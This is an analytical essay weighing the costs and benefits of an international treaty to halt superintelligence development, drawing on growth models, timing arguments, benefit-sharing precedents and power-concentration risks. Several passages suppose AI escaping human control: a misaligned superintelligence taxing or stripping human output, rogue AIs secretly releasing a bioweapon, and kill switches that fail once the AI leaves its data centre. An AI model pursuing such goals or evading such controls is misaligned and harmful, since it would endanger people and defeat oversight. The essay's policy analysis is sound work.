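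*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) also estimates what safety is worth. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head ($85,000). For comparison, Jones points to Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI is justified in most of his scenarios, even for people who care nothing about future generations.

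By a rough estimate using the same values, a treaty that prevented the whole 19% gain, which would otherwise have arrived evenly over 20 years, would cost the average American about $160,000 in total. The treaty would be worth that cost if it reduced the risk of death by at least 1.6 percentage points.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should use an AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. Each year of use raises consumption per person at a rate g and carries a risk δ of extinction. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that anyone is alive to enjoy it is e^(−δT). The benefit that a person gets from consumption c is:

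u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1

Death counts as zero, and the constant ū makes life better than death. The parameter γ, risk aversion, sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, which economists call log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same benefit, so the total can grow without limit. When γ is above 1, the total never exceeds ū, however rich people become.

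Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and average American consumption at $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption. This ratio is v. One more year of AI brings a gain of g, the growth rate, and an expected loss of δ × v, where δ is the yearly risk from AI. Society should therefore stop AI when v reaches g/δ, and the highest yearly risk worth accepting is g/v. If AI raises growth to 10%, Americans today should accept a risk of up to 1.7% a year.

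If the risk is 1% a year, AI is worth using until v reaches 10. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable and v rises. At γ = 2, v equals ū × c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's. Since v is now 6, ū must be 7, and v reaches 10 when consumption is 11/7, or 1.57, times today's. At 10% growth this takes 4.5 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 4%. Under log utility, v rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10.

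| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of use | Consumption afterwards, as a multiple of today's | Risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

At a risk of 2% a year, society should stop using AI immediately in all three cases. Jones says he made up both the 1% and 2% figures. Nobody can tell these risks apart for a technology that does not exist, yet under log utility the recommended time using AI falls from 40 years at 1% to none at 2%.

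### How longer lives change the answer

An AI that could make the economy grow by 10% a year might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones therefore has a second version of his model, in which society adopts AI once, which carries a single risk of extinction and may also lower the death rate. At γ = 2, lifetime welfare is 7/r − 1/(r + g), where r is the death rate plus 1% for impatience.

In one model, 1% of people die each year without AI and growth is 2%, which gives a welfare level of 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, welfare rises to only 342, so society should reject any risk of extinction above 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise welfare to only 350 and justify a risk of 7.1%. If AI raises growth to 10% and also halves the death rate, welfare rises to 458 and the break-even risk to 29%. Halving the death rate has a larger effect because the model assumes that extra years of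 life keep their value as people get richer, while extra money is worth less.

Those figures compare AI now with no AI ever. Most draft treaties propose a moratorium, which costs less than a permanent ban because the benefits still arrive, though too late for some. Jones's formula can be extended to this case. Suppose the world waits, makes AI completely safe and then adopts it. The delay is worth it if the risk of adopting AI today is higher than this:

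| Length of delay | AI brings only growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.6% | 5.8% |
| 20 years | 2.7% | 10% |
| 50 years | 4.2% | 19% |
| For ever | 4.9% | 29% |

People who accept AI researchers' median estimate of the risk, which is 5% or 10% depending on the question, should therefore favour a 20-year moratorium if AI brings only growth. If AI also brings much longer lives, they could reasonably support or oppose one. If 20 years of safety work only halved the risk, the threshold in the right-hand column would rise from 10% to 16%. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended Jones's model to let a pause improve safety. After correcting an error in the code, Houlden found that some pause is best under certain settings.

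Medical exemptions like those in the MIRI draft reduce the harm from delay. If specialised medical AI alone achieved half the fall in the death rate as soon as the treaty began, the threshold for a 20-year delay would drop from 10% to about 6%. But patients would need the exempted systems to work nearly as well as a general one, and nobody knows whether they would.

Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse, because nobody would be left to recover. They should therefore accept less risk than he calculates.

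### The old, the sick and the poor

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest case against a long delay. He considers only the interests of people now alive. About 170,000 of them die every day, so he compares superintelligence with risky surgery for a fatal disease. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. An immediate launch then increases life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

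Few people would take such odds. Bostrom himself observes that most would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He also considers waiting while safety research continues. His formula for the best delay is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months when the risk today is 20%, and nine years when it is 50%.

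These delays are probably too short. Bostrom uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, the constant rate that corresponds to a life expectancy of 40 more years. But 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population. The formula therefore counts about three times as many deaths in the first years of a delay as actually occur. With the real rate, the best delay at a 20% risk increases from eight months to about 11 years, or slightly less because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

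The formula also shows how much people's interests differ. Suppose the risk today is 50%. A person with a 10% chance of dying within a year, roughly that of an 85-year-old in a rich country, should want to wait about four months. A person with a 1% chance, roughly that of a 60-year-old, should want to wait about 17 years. Bostrom adds that an old person may still prefer a longer delay for a grandchild's sake, and a young person may prefer a shorter one for a sick parent's.

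Poor people also have less to lose and more to gain. In Jones's model at γ = 2, an average American should accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7% for growth of 10%. Someone with half that consumption should accept up to 4%, and someone with twice as much should accept up to 0.8%. The formula fails for the very poor because it implies that living on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than death, which billions of people would dispute. But the general point seems right. Bostrom concludes that a policy that prioritises the worst off should favour an earlier launch.

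He does not support an immediate launch in every case. He advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning they should reach the necessary ability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full use. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the real system. The MIRI draft would stop development much earlier. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where it makes sense to brake before seeing the edge. Pausing late sacrifices less than pausing early, but it works only if developers recognise the last safe moment to stop.

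A reader of the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that its calculations leave out nearly every moral and practical problem, and that people would still cite them to argue for acceleration. Bostrom replied that the interests of existing people might be one part of a sound view, and that he was not defending them as the whole of it. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström calls such accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances, although he is 58 and by Bostrom's reasoning should be more impatient than most people.

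### Workers, owners and the leading states

Scher and colleagues argue that people who do not fear extinction may still want a halt because it would prevent mass unemployment. They suggest that governments could make a solution to unemployment a condition for lifting the ban.

So far the evidence of job losses is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford studied American payroll records up to July 2025. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in exposed occupations to official records up to 2024, and found that AI had almost no average effect on pay or hours. Both studies cover periods when models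 were far weaker than those of late 2026.

A treaty like MIRI's would prevent only the job losses that better models would cause. It would not bring back the jobs that young programmers have already lost, because employers could keep using the models that replaced them. Employers might replace many more people with the same models, since companies take years to reorganise their work around a new technology.

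Job losses from AI would do less harm if they were spread over more years. Suppose AI eliminates a fifth of all jobs. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year. If the losses took 20 years, employers could cut 1% of jobs a year through retirements alone, without dismissing anyone. If they took two years, employers would have to cut 10% a year, and about 15% of all workers would need new jobs almost at once. Much smaller shocks have done lasting damage. David Autor and his colleagues estimate that the United States lost about two million jobs to Chinese imports between 1999 and 2011, and many of the towns affected had still not recovered a decade later.

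Workers also lose something from a delay, because they are patients and customers as well. A 25-year-old translator with decades of work ahead has good reason to want a delay, but a 64-year-old with heart disease and a pension invested in shares has much less.

The owners of AI companies would lose the growth priced into their shares, though some would collect rents from existing models. In the United States, these losses would fall mainly on the rich, since the wealthiest tenth of households own about nine-tenths of the shares held by households. Pension funds would spread some of the loss more widely.

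The United States has the largest lead to give up. But Americans are rich, and in Jones's model the rich should be the most cautious. China's GDP per head is about a sixth of America's at market exchange rates, so its people have more to gain from growth and its government might need more persuading. But China would also benefit from a treaty, because it would stop the American lead from growing. Promising both countries a share of later benefits would help persuade them and give each less reason to cheat.

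### Countries without chips or frontier companies

Chesterman (2026) reports in *Silicon Sovereigns* that over a hundred states have taken no part in any of the main international efforts to govern AI that a UN advisory body examined, while all seven G7 members have joined every one. Chesterman writes that many people in developing countries worry less about the misuse of AI than about "missed uses and being left behind". To them, a ban could look like rich countries denying others the benefits they have already gained from AI.

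However, a ban on better models would not take away existing AI, and many poor countries lack the means to use it. About 750 million people have no stable electricity, and more than two billion have no internet connection. A village clinic without power could use neither a current model nor a superintelligence. Members could still download open-weight models and train them further within the MIRI limits, for example on a language that American companies have neglected.

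Historically, how widely a technology is used seems to have mattered more than when it was invented. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found that over the past two centuries, new technologies have reached poor countries faster and faster, but the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively people use them has widened. If frontier AI stopped advancing for 20 years, poor countries would have time to catch up in using it.

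Still, the treaty would not by itself speed up that spread, and it might slow it. Limits on chip research and production would keep models more expensive to run than they would otherwise be, and users in poor countries are the most sensitive to price. People in those countries would also go without any cheap medicine that a better model would have discovered, even if they would never have used the model themselves.

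### Ways of sharing the benefits

Benefit sharing means giving states or people who do not own frontier AI a share of its income or access to it. Access is the simplest form. Scher and colleagues would offer it to members, but do not specify how much or at what price. A treaty could oblige companies to serve every member on equal terms, or set up shared data centres for countries that have none. Members could withdraw access from a state that cheats, so a state that depends on access would want it guaranteed.

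In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear materials and knowledge with countries that promised not to seek the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty adopted a similar exchange, and Scher describes nuclear power as compensation to the states that gave up weapons. The exchange delivered rather little. Of the treaty's 186 members without a right to nuclear weapons, only about 25 generate nuclear electricity, and South Africa is the only one in Africa. The IAEA's fund for technical cooperation, which pays for things like cancer treatment and pest control, has had about €90 million a year for some 150 countries, or about €600,000 each.

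The sharing also helped at least one country build a bomb. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in that reactor. A treaty on superintelligence would carry a similar risk if it provided for sharing chips without inspecting them, since the same chips can run and train models.

The Montreal Protocol has a better record. It gave developing countries until 2010 to stop using CFCs, 14 years longer than rich ones, and its fund paid the extra costs of switching. Apart from small exemptions, they met the deadline. By the early 2020s the fund had approved nearly $4 billion for projects in more than 140 countries. Rich members agreed to a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026, about $320 million a year. At 2025 prices, that would buy around 10,000 H100 chips a year, not counting buildings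 or electricity.

The Montreal fund succeeded partly because a factory could work out what a new cooling system cost, but nobody can calculate what Kenya would have earned from an AI that was never built. A similar fund for AI would also need more money. Scher compares the CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's 2025 stock market value of $4 trillion, but comparing sales is fairer. At the rate of its latest quarter, Nvidia sells about $460 billion of products a year, 46 times the CFC market. A fund of the same size relative to sales would need about $15 billion a year.

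In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a "windfall clause," in which AI companies promise to give away part of any enormous future profits. Companies might agree because the promise costs little while such profits look unlikely. In one illustration, a company would pay nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the portion between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the portion between 1% and 10%, and 50% on everything above that.

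A cap on training would make this clause almost worthless. World output is about $115 trillion, so payments would start at a yearly profit of about $115 billion. In the earlier illustration, Anthropic's profit under a cap was $27 billion, so it would owe nothing. An ordinary levy of half that profit would raise $13.5 billion a year, nearly enough to pay for a fund on the Montreal scale.

Companies can also withdraw voluntary promises to share profits before any money is paid. In 2019 OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their money and promised the rest to its non-profit parent. It removed the limit when it restructured in 2025, and the non-profit received a stake of about 26% instead. That stake may prove very valuable, but the company was able to renegotiate its own promise. A treaty could make such promises legally binding, though governments have broken promises to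 share too. Covax, the international scheme to share Covid-19 vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses in 2021. It reached its first billion only in January 2022, after rich countries had bought most of the early supply.

### Whether a ban would freeze inequality

Critics can argue that a ban would preserve today's inequalities and offer the losers a promise that rich countries might not keep. A country that hoped to skip a stage of development, as many African countries skipped landline telephones, would have to wait. Bostrom also warns that a pause could cause a recession and lower people's hopes, making them fight harder over a fixed amount of wealth.

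Supporters of delay reply that a race could widen the same inequalities much faster. Chesterman summarises an argument by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson that new machines do not raise wages by themselves. Workers in the industrial revolution benefited only after they had organised and forced employers and governments to share the gains. Workers whom AI can fully replace would find that harder, because a strike would no longer stop production. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have made a related argument about poor countries, many of which grew by selling the products of cheap labour. If machines in rich countries do the same work more cheaply, poor countries lose their main advantage.

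An example shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that under a treaty a rich country and a poor one both grow by 2% a year for 20 years, so the ratio between their incomes stays the same. Without a treaty, the rich country grows by 10% a year. If cheap AI services raise the poor country's growth to 3%, the ratio almost quadruples, but the poor country ends up 22% richer than under the treaty. If the loss of its export industries cuts its growth to 1%, it ends up 18% poorer than under the treaty.

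Nobody knows which of these is more likely, and the answer may differ between a country that exports copper and one that exports call-centre work. In the second case, the poor country would depend on transfers from foreigners who owed it nothing. It can ask for a share of the benefits in return for signing a treaty, because the members want it to sign and accept inspections. It might have little to offer a company or superpower that had already won the race.

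## Whether a treaty or a race concentrates power more

A company or superpower that won the race could have almost unlimited power over everyone else, which is one of the main arguments for a treaty. But a treaty strong enough to stop the race would also give somebody a great deal of power. How dangerous that is depends on the treaty. Nobody has a superintelligence under a ban, including the governments that enforce it, whereas a joint project lets several governments build one and forbid everyone else to compete with them.

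### One enforcement system for the whole world

Scher and colleagues included the monitored chip sites, the tracking of researchers and the two-member council in the MIRI draft for safety reasons. But together, these measures would let a small group of officials identify and stop people doing serious AI work almost anywhere in the world.

Suppose a university team trains a model that helps journalists get around censorship. A hostile government could report the training run as suspicious, and inspectors could switch off the cluster while they investigated. Today the team could move abroad, but under a worldwide treaty it would face the same inspectors there, and they would already have a file on its members.

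Twentieth-century dictatorships always had foreign rivals. East Germans watched West German television, and in 1989 tens of thousands escaped through Hungary. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that totalitarian states weakened partly because people could compare them with richer and freer countries, so a totalitarian world government might last much longer. An AI treaty is far from a world government, since its members would keep their own armies, courts and elections. But if the council abused its control over AI, no outsider would have better AI with which to resist, because the treaty is meant to prevent outsiders from building it.

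Temporary powers also tend to last. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave American investigators wider access to business records under a provision that was due to expire in 2005. Congress kept renewing it, and the National Security Agency used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Scher and colleagues mention American surveillance as a precedent for the draft's monitoring, but it is also a precedent for abuse. A leak, a court ruling and a vote in Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, but a treaty body, unlike Congress, would have no voters of its own.

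Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse their system, and they suggest narrow legal powers, control by several countries and openness about how officials use those powers. *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, expresses less concern. It argues that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies, that one more ban adds little to that power, and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism.

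The nuclear comparison is only partly reassuring. Few people have a private use for enriched uranium, whereas the chips in a data centre also run the models that people consult about their health, marriages and politics. An inspector who can check what those chips are doing is closer to people's private lives than one who counts fuel rods. The supplement's best reply is that cutting-edge AI still takes a huge number of specialised chips, so for now inspectors can leave ordinary users alone. If developers could one day do the same work on a laptop, inspectors would have to enforce the treaty in people's homes.

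### How a race could leave a few people in charge

Scher and colleagues think the world is heading for something much worse than their treaty. An aligned superintelligence could give its owner unrivalled economic and military power. They expect a private company to build it, perhaps with help from government agencies and with little public oversight, so that one to ten people would control it. They do not explain how they reached this range, which presumably covers a chief executive, a few colleagues and possibly some officials.

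William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain how such control could grow into a world government in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). They assume alignment is possible, so the developer has to decide whom its AGI will obey. The obvious choice is the developer's own board. If the AGI quickly improves itself into superintelligence, the board might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and sabotage anyone else's attempt to catch up. The board could choose to hand power back to elected governments, but nobody could force it to.

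This chain of events requires AI progress to be fast, last a long time and depend little on outsiders. If the nearest rival stays only a few months behind and new abilities take years to change armies and factories, nobody gets that far ahead. MacAskill and Hadshar call their examples speculative, and one outcome they list is that not much happens.

They also disagree with Scher and colleagues about companies. They think a company is the least likely kind of developer to end up ruling the world, because its government starts with far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. Anthropic's response to the American order of June 2026 supports this view, since the company disabled its two best models the same evening. But a government takeover would not necessarily spread power more widely. MacAskill and Hadshar expect it to produce a hasty government project without foreign partners, and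 a president with an obedient superintelligence could be as dangerous as a chief executive with one.

Power could also concentrate slowly, without anybody seizing it. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how this might happen. Governments want growth and fear China, so they first exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. They then subsidise the industry, protect it from spies and favour a few companies. With cheap capital and lighter regulation, these companies buy up chip makers, power plants and the businesses that use AI.

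They can also extract money from businesses they do not own. Suppose a firm saves $10 million a year by replacing its accountants with AI. Once it has dismissed them and reorganised its work, the AI supplier can raise its fee by almost $10 million before the firm would prefer to hire accountants again. Suppliers can do this only if there are few of them or they act together. Where they can, Carvalho expects them to gain political power too, because a supplier could cut off a critic's business or stop most of a foreign country's office work. He compares this to a national strike called by the company instead of by workers.

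More fundamentally, the rich might stop needing everyone else. European elites accepted wider voting rights and welfare states partly because workers could riot or stop the factories. If machines do the work and the policing, that threat disappears. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which grow its food and clean its house. The family no longer pays wages or sells anything, so the state has little to tax, and the family has no practical reason to care whether its neighbours can read.

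Carvalho presents this as a worst case. If AGI turned out to be cheap, many countries could run their own and the leading companies would have less market power, but workers would not regain their bargaining power. The history of oil gives some reason for hope. Norway's government has earned vast sums from an industry with few workers and remains a democracy, while several Gulf monarchies have used similar income to avoid democratizing. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that countries should strengthen theirs before AGI arrives.

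A training cap would slow this process by keeping employers dependent on people for whatever existing models cannot do. Carvalho, however, thinks slowing AI down would be unwise and nearly impossible. He would rather aim competition policy at economic control than at consumer prices, choose some legislators by lot, and have rich countries outside the United States build their own AI. A treaty like MIRI's would forbid those countries from building AI above the cap, so a government that shares his fears would have to choose between that remedy and the treaty.

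In his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio says that under any of these arrangements, no single person, company or government should be able to abuse AGI at everyone else's expense. He worries about companies that capture their governments, governments that oppress their citizens and an autocratic world government. He argues that even if we knew how to control a superintelligence, we would still lack the political institutions to prevent its abuse.

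The race fails this standard if its winner gets a decisive advantage. The MIRI draft meets it as worded, since neither founder can act through the council alone, but the two could abuse the council together. Bengio also thinks a treaty must prevent countries from using AI to dominate others, including economically, and must share AI's benefits. A cap on training does not do that, because the owners of existing large models could still use them to pressure countries that have none.

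For AI at human level or above, Bengio would rather let a small number of organisations build the most capable systems than give everyone a powerful AI so that nobody can dominate. These organisations would have representatives of the public and independent scientists on their boards, and would give outside researchers controlled access. He argues that if everyone had such an AI, a few rogue AIs could build a biological weapon in secret and release it before the well-behaved majority had found a cure. Human attackers are usually deterred by the risk that such a weapon would harm them too, but this would not deter an AI whose goal was to eliminate humanity.

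### Comparing the two risks

A simple formula helps to compare the treaty with the race. Let R be the chance that a race ends in lasting domination or loss of control. Let f be the chance that a treaty fails and the race resumes, and let a be the chance of lasting abuse that the treaty adds. If these outcomes are all equally bad, the race carries a risk of R and the treaty a risk of a + fR. The treaty is therefore better when:

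a < (1 − f)R

If R is 20% and f is 50%, the treaty still leaves a 10% risk from the resumed race. The treaty is safer than the race as long as its abuse adds less than 10 percentage points of risk.

An overall risk of 10% implies a higher risk among the treaties that last. If only a treaty that held could lead to permanent tyranny, and half of all treaties held, one in five of those would have to end that way. This seems high for a body that owns no superintelligence and whose members keep their own armies, though there is no record of such bodies from which to estimate the risk.

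People disagree about every term, and the limit on a moves a lot with their beliefs. The percentages here are invented.

| What someone believes | R | f | The treaty is safer if a is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| AI improves slowly, rivals stay close and governments can restrain companies | 4% | 50% | 2% |
| Hardly anyone could control a superintelligence | 80% | 50% | 40% |
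| States can easily hide forbidden training | 20% | 90% | 2% |
| Frightened members will stay loyal and inspections will work | 20% | 20% | 16% |

Carvalho's fear of concentration implies a high *R*, but the pressures that he thinks make a slowdown impossible would also tempt members to leave a treaty, which implies a high *f*. The estimate of *a* depends mostly on how much inspectors can see, how many governments must agree before anyone can use the treaty's powers, and whether the body that holds those powers also has the best AI.

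R combines two dangers that partly exclude each other. Nobody can rule the world through a superintelligence that does not obey. Suppose the race is certain to produce one, k is the chance that its builders can control it, and d is the chance that people in control would use it to dominate everyone for good. If losing control is always a disaster, then:

R = kd + (1 − k)

With d at 20%, someone who is 90% confident of control faces an 18% risk of domination and a 10% risk of losing control. For someone who is only 10% confident, the risks are 2% and 90%. Scher and colleagues are much closer to the second view, since they say nobody knows how to align advanced AI. Their claim about one to ten people applies only if somebody manages to do so. Given their views on alignment, those people would probably not stay in control for long. The claim therefore matters most to readers who are more hopeful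 about alignment than Scher and colleagues are.

This also means that better alignment research can lower the total risk while leaving politicians with a greater risk of tyranny to prevent. In the example, as confidence in control rises from 10% to 90%, the risk of domination grows from 2% to 18%, but the total risk, R, falls from 92% to 28%.

If a treaty failed, the race that followed might be riskier than the original, because governments might have started secret programmes and more countries might have caught up with the frontier. If the later race carried a 30% risk instead of 20%, the limit on a in the first example would fall from 10% to 5%. At 40%, even a treaty that nobody abused would be no better than racing from the start. But if researchers used the delay well and the later race carried only a 10% risk, the limit would rise to 15%.

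The outcomes may also differ in how bad they are, since people can sometimes overthrow a tyranny but cannot recover from extinction. If R consisted entirely of extinction, and extinction were twice as bad as lasting abuse under a treaty, the limit would double to 20%. A person who thinks permanent totalitarianism is worse than extinction would set the limit below 10%.

R leaves out war, which a race could cause if a country attacked a rival's data centres before they produced a superintelligence. If war added 4 percentage points of equally bad outcomes, R would rise to 24% and the limit to 12%. However, members of the MIRI treaty could also attack data centres to enforce it, and the risk of war from such attacks would count towards the 12% limit.

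A fair comparison must also account for other ways to make the race less dangerous. *How to make the future better* suggests restricting uses of AI that would help someone carry out a coup, and buying military AI from several suppliers so that no single supplier can disable or take over an army. If such measures cut R in the first example from 20% to 10%, a treaty would be worth having only if it added less than 5%. These measures would do little against a superintelligence that nobody controls, so people who think loss of control is the main danger can largely ignore this adjustment.

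A ban probably creates less risk of lasting domination than a race with a fast, clear winner. The ban's enforcers could do a lot of harm with registers and inspectors, but police powers are a much weaker tool than an obedient superintelligence. The case for a ban is much weaker if AI progress is slow enough for governments and competitors to keep up with the leader. A joint project is harder to defend on these grounds, because it could give its owners both police powers and a superintelligence.

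### A joint project as a deliberate monopoly

The formula assumes that a treaty prevents superintelligence while it lasts, but a joint project aims to build superintelligence. MacAskill sets out a detailed plan for such a project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The project's members would ban frontier training outside it, and countries that refused to stop would lose all AI-related trade. He wants the project to have a monopoly because, without close competitors, it could pause for a few months at a dangerous moment.

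Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what the AI should value or who may have a copy of it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Four of the nine could therefore block a major American proposal, but they could not pass their own if the United States opposed it.

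MacAskill adds some physical protection. Every founder would have a switch that could disable the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. If engineers can make this work, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and six founders would have to combine their parts to run it. These measures should deter an American government from taking over the project before it succeeds. They would be less useful afterwards, because a government with a working superintelligence might get round the switches or use the superintelligence to help build a replacement.

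*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a successful global project could become powerful relative to any single member. It would also need perhaps unprecedented coordination. Forethought acknowledges the risk of abuse, and adds that bureaucracy could make the project incompetent enough to lose control of its AI. The project would also speed up development, because it would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt.

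In the formula, these accidents count toward the risk that a treaty is allowed to add. In the first example, the treaty has a 50% chance of lasting and is allowed to add at most 10% of risk. If a project that went ahead had a 10% chance of losing control, that would account for 5 percentage points overall. The chance of lasting abuse would then have to stay below 5% instead of 10%, even though the project's owners would have a superintelligence to abuse.

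MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a joint project to one run by a single government if the winning project may end up governing the world, because the other members could resist if one became a dictatorship. They would make the first arrangement temporary, so that members could design a better one once they understood the technology. They would also fix each country's votes in advance. Otherwise a country could gain votes by creating millions of digital citizens, or by raising children with robots.

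Their model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. Under its interim agreement of 1964, an American company held about 61% of the votes. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, allowed no member more than 40%. So a dominant founder has given up a majority before. But a superintelligence might let the United States do without its partners, which Intelsat's satellites did not.

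More controversially, MacAskill and Hadshar want only democracies to govern the project. They doubt that the United States would accept anything broader, and they cite a survey in 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. They also argue that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while expanding from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more.

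Counting in orders of magnitude makes the exclusion of most of humanity look small. An Indian or a Nigerian would reasonably ask why a government they did not elect should decide what a superintelligence may do to them. MacAskill and Hadshar do want outsiders to receive large benefits and credible promises that the project will respect their sovereignty. They want this partly for safety, because a country that expects foreign rule might steal the model, cut corners to catch up or bomb the data centres.

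A monopoly could also make things worse if the superintelligence escaped control. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models a misaligned superintelligence that cares nothing for people but wants what they produce. If several compete and people can move between them, each has a reason to take only part of people's output, because they would otherwise leave. A monopolist doesn't face this constraint, though it may still leave people enough to keep working so that it can continue to take what they produce.

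The monopolist's choice depends on its patience. Let S be what it gets by stealing everything now, s what it gets in each later period from people who have lost the means or the will to produce, T what it gets in every period from a moderate tax, and δ the value it places on the next period relative to this one. It taxes when:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the superintelligence taxes when δ is at least 0.5. The same condition applies when it has competitors. But if it is impatient, people who can flee to a rival lose less afterwards than people who are trapped. By this reasoning, a joint project has a hidden drawback, because there would be only one superintelligence and people would have nowhere to flee.

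Thompson concludes that catastrophe is less certain than many safety researchers think. The weak point in his argument is the assumption that people would still produce something worth taxing. He argues that a superintelligence would leave mundane work to humans and save its own effort for harder problems. But people use land and energy, and if robots could produce more with the same resources, a patient superintelligence would have no reason to keep the people it taxes. Competition among several superintelligences would not help those people.

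### Dividing the power to stop

A treaty could limit abuse by separating the power to develop AI from the power to halt it. In a design called multi-sovereign deterrence, an international organisation gathers most of the world's frontier computing into a few sites and develops AI there. The organisation itself may use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as safety research and defence. A vote by about 30% of member states can shut down computing anywhere in the system, even against the organisation's wishes. As a last resort, a state with capable missiles could destroy a site, so the sites would be far from cities.

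The low threshold for ordering a halt makes it hard for a group of governments to protect a dangerous project. Suppose ten members have one vote each, and each has a 30% chance of supporting an abuse, independently of the others. If any three can order a halt, the abuse continues only if at least eight members support it, which has a 0.2% chance of happening. If a halt needs six votes, the abuse continues if at least five members support it, and the chance rises to 15%.

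But a low threshold also makes it easier to stop a harmless project. If each of ten members has a 30% chance of wanting a halt for selfish reasons, there is a 62% chance that at least three will want one, but only a 5% chance that at least six will. Both calculations assume that members decide independently, but allies tend to vote together. A bloc of three could demand a larger share of the benefits by threatening to shut down computers that other countries' hospitals and banks relied on.

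This trade-off is more favourable under a ban, because mistakenly halting a training run delays a product but does not necessarily interrupt a service. Members could let a small minority stop a suspicious run but require a large majority to raise the cap. Under the MIRI draft's consensus rule, either founder could block a halt to its own project.

The missiles are a poorer safeguard. Only a few states could use them, so the strongest countries would have a veto that the others lacked. A government might also not accept a strike on its largest data centre as routine enforcement. Like the switches in the Forethought plan, missiles are useful only while the AI is still confined to the data centre.

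Dividing the power to shut down AI systems does not limit surveillance. Under multi-sovereign deterrence, the organisation would monitor everything its AI systems exchanged with the outside world and would know what every member had asked them to do. Thirty per cent of the members could turn off the machines, but a corrupt official would already have the records. A treaty could also divide the records among separate bodies in different countries. The inspectors who count chips do not need the names of researchers, and the people who interview researchers do not need to know what anyone asks a chatbot. Each body could delete its records after a fixed time, and a court could decide when one body may see what another has.

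## How the effects change as algorithms improve and the treaty ends

A fixed cap on training weakens as algorithms improve, so inspectors would have more to watch every year. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then after three years a training run at their cap of 10^24 FLOP will match one that takes 27 times as much compute today. To keep the same abilities out of reach, the technical body would have to divide both the cap and the limit on unmonitored clusters by 27. The cluster limit would fall from 16 H100 chips to about 0.6 of a chip.

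### How fast the cap would weaken

The threefold estimate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, but not the later stages that taught models to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold, also from a 2024 study, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold.

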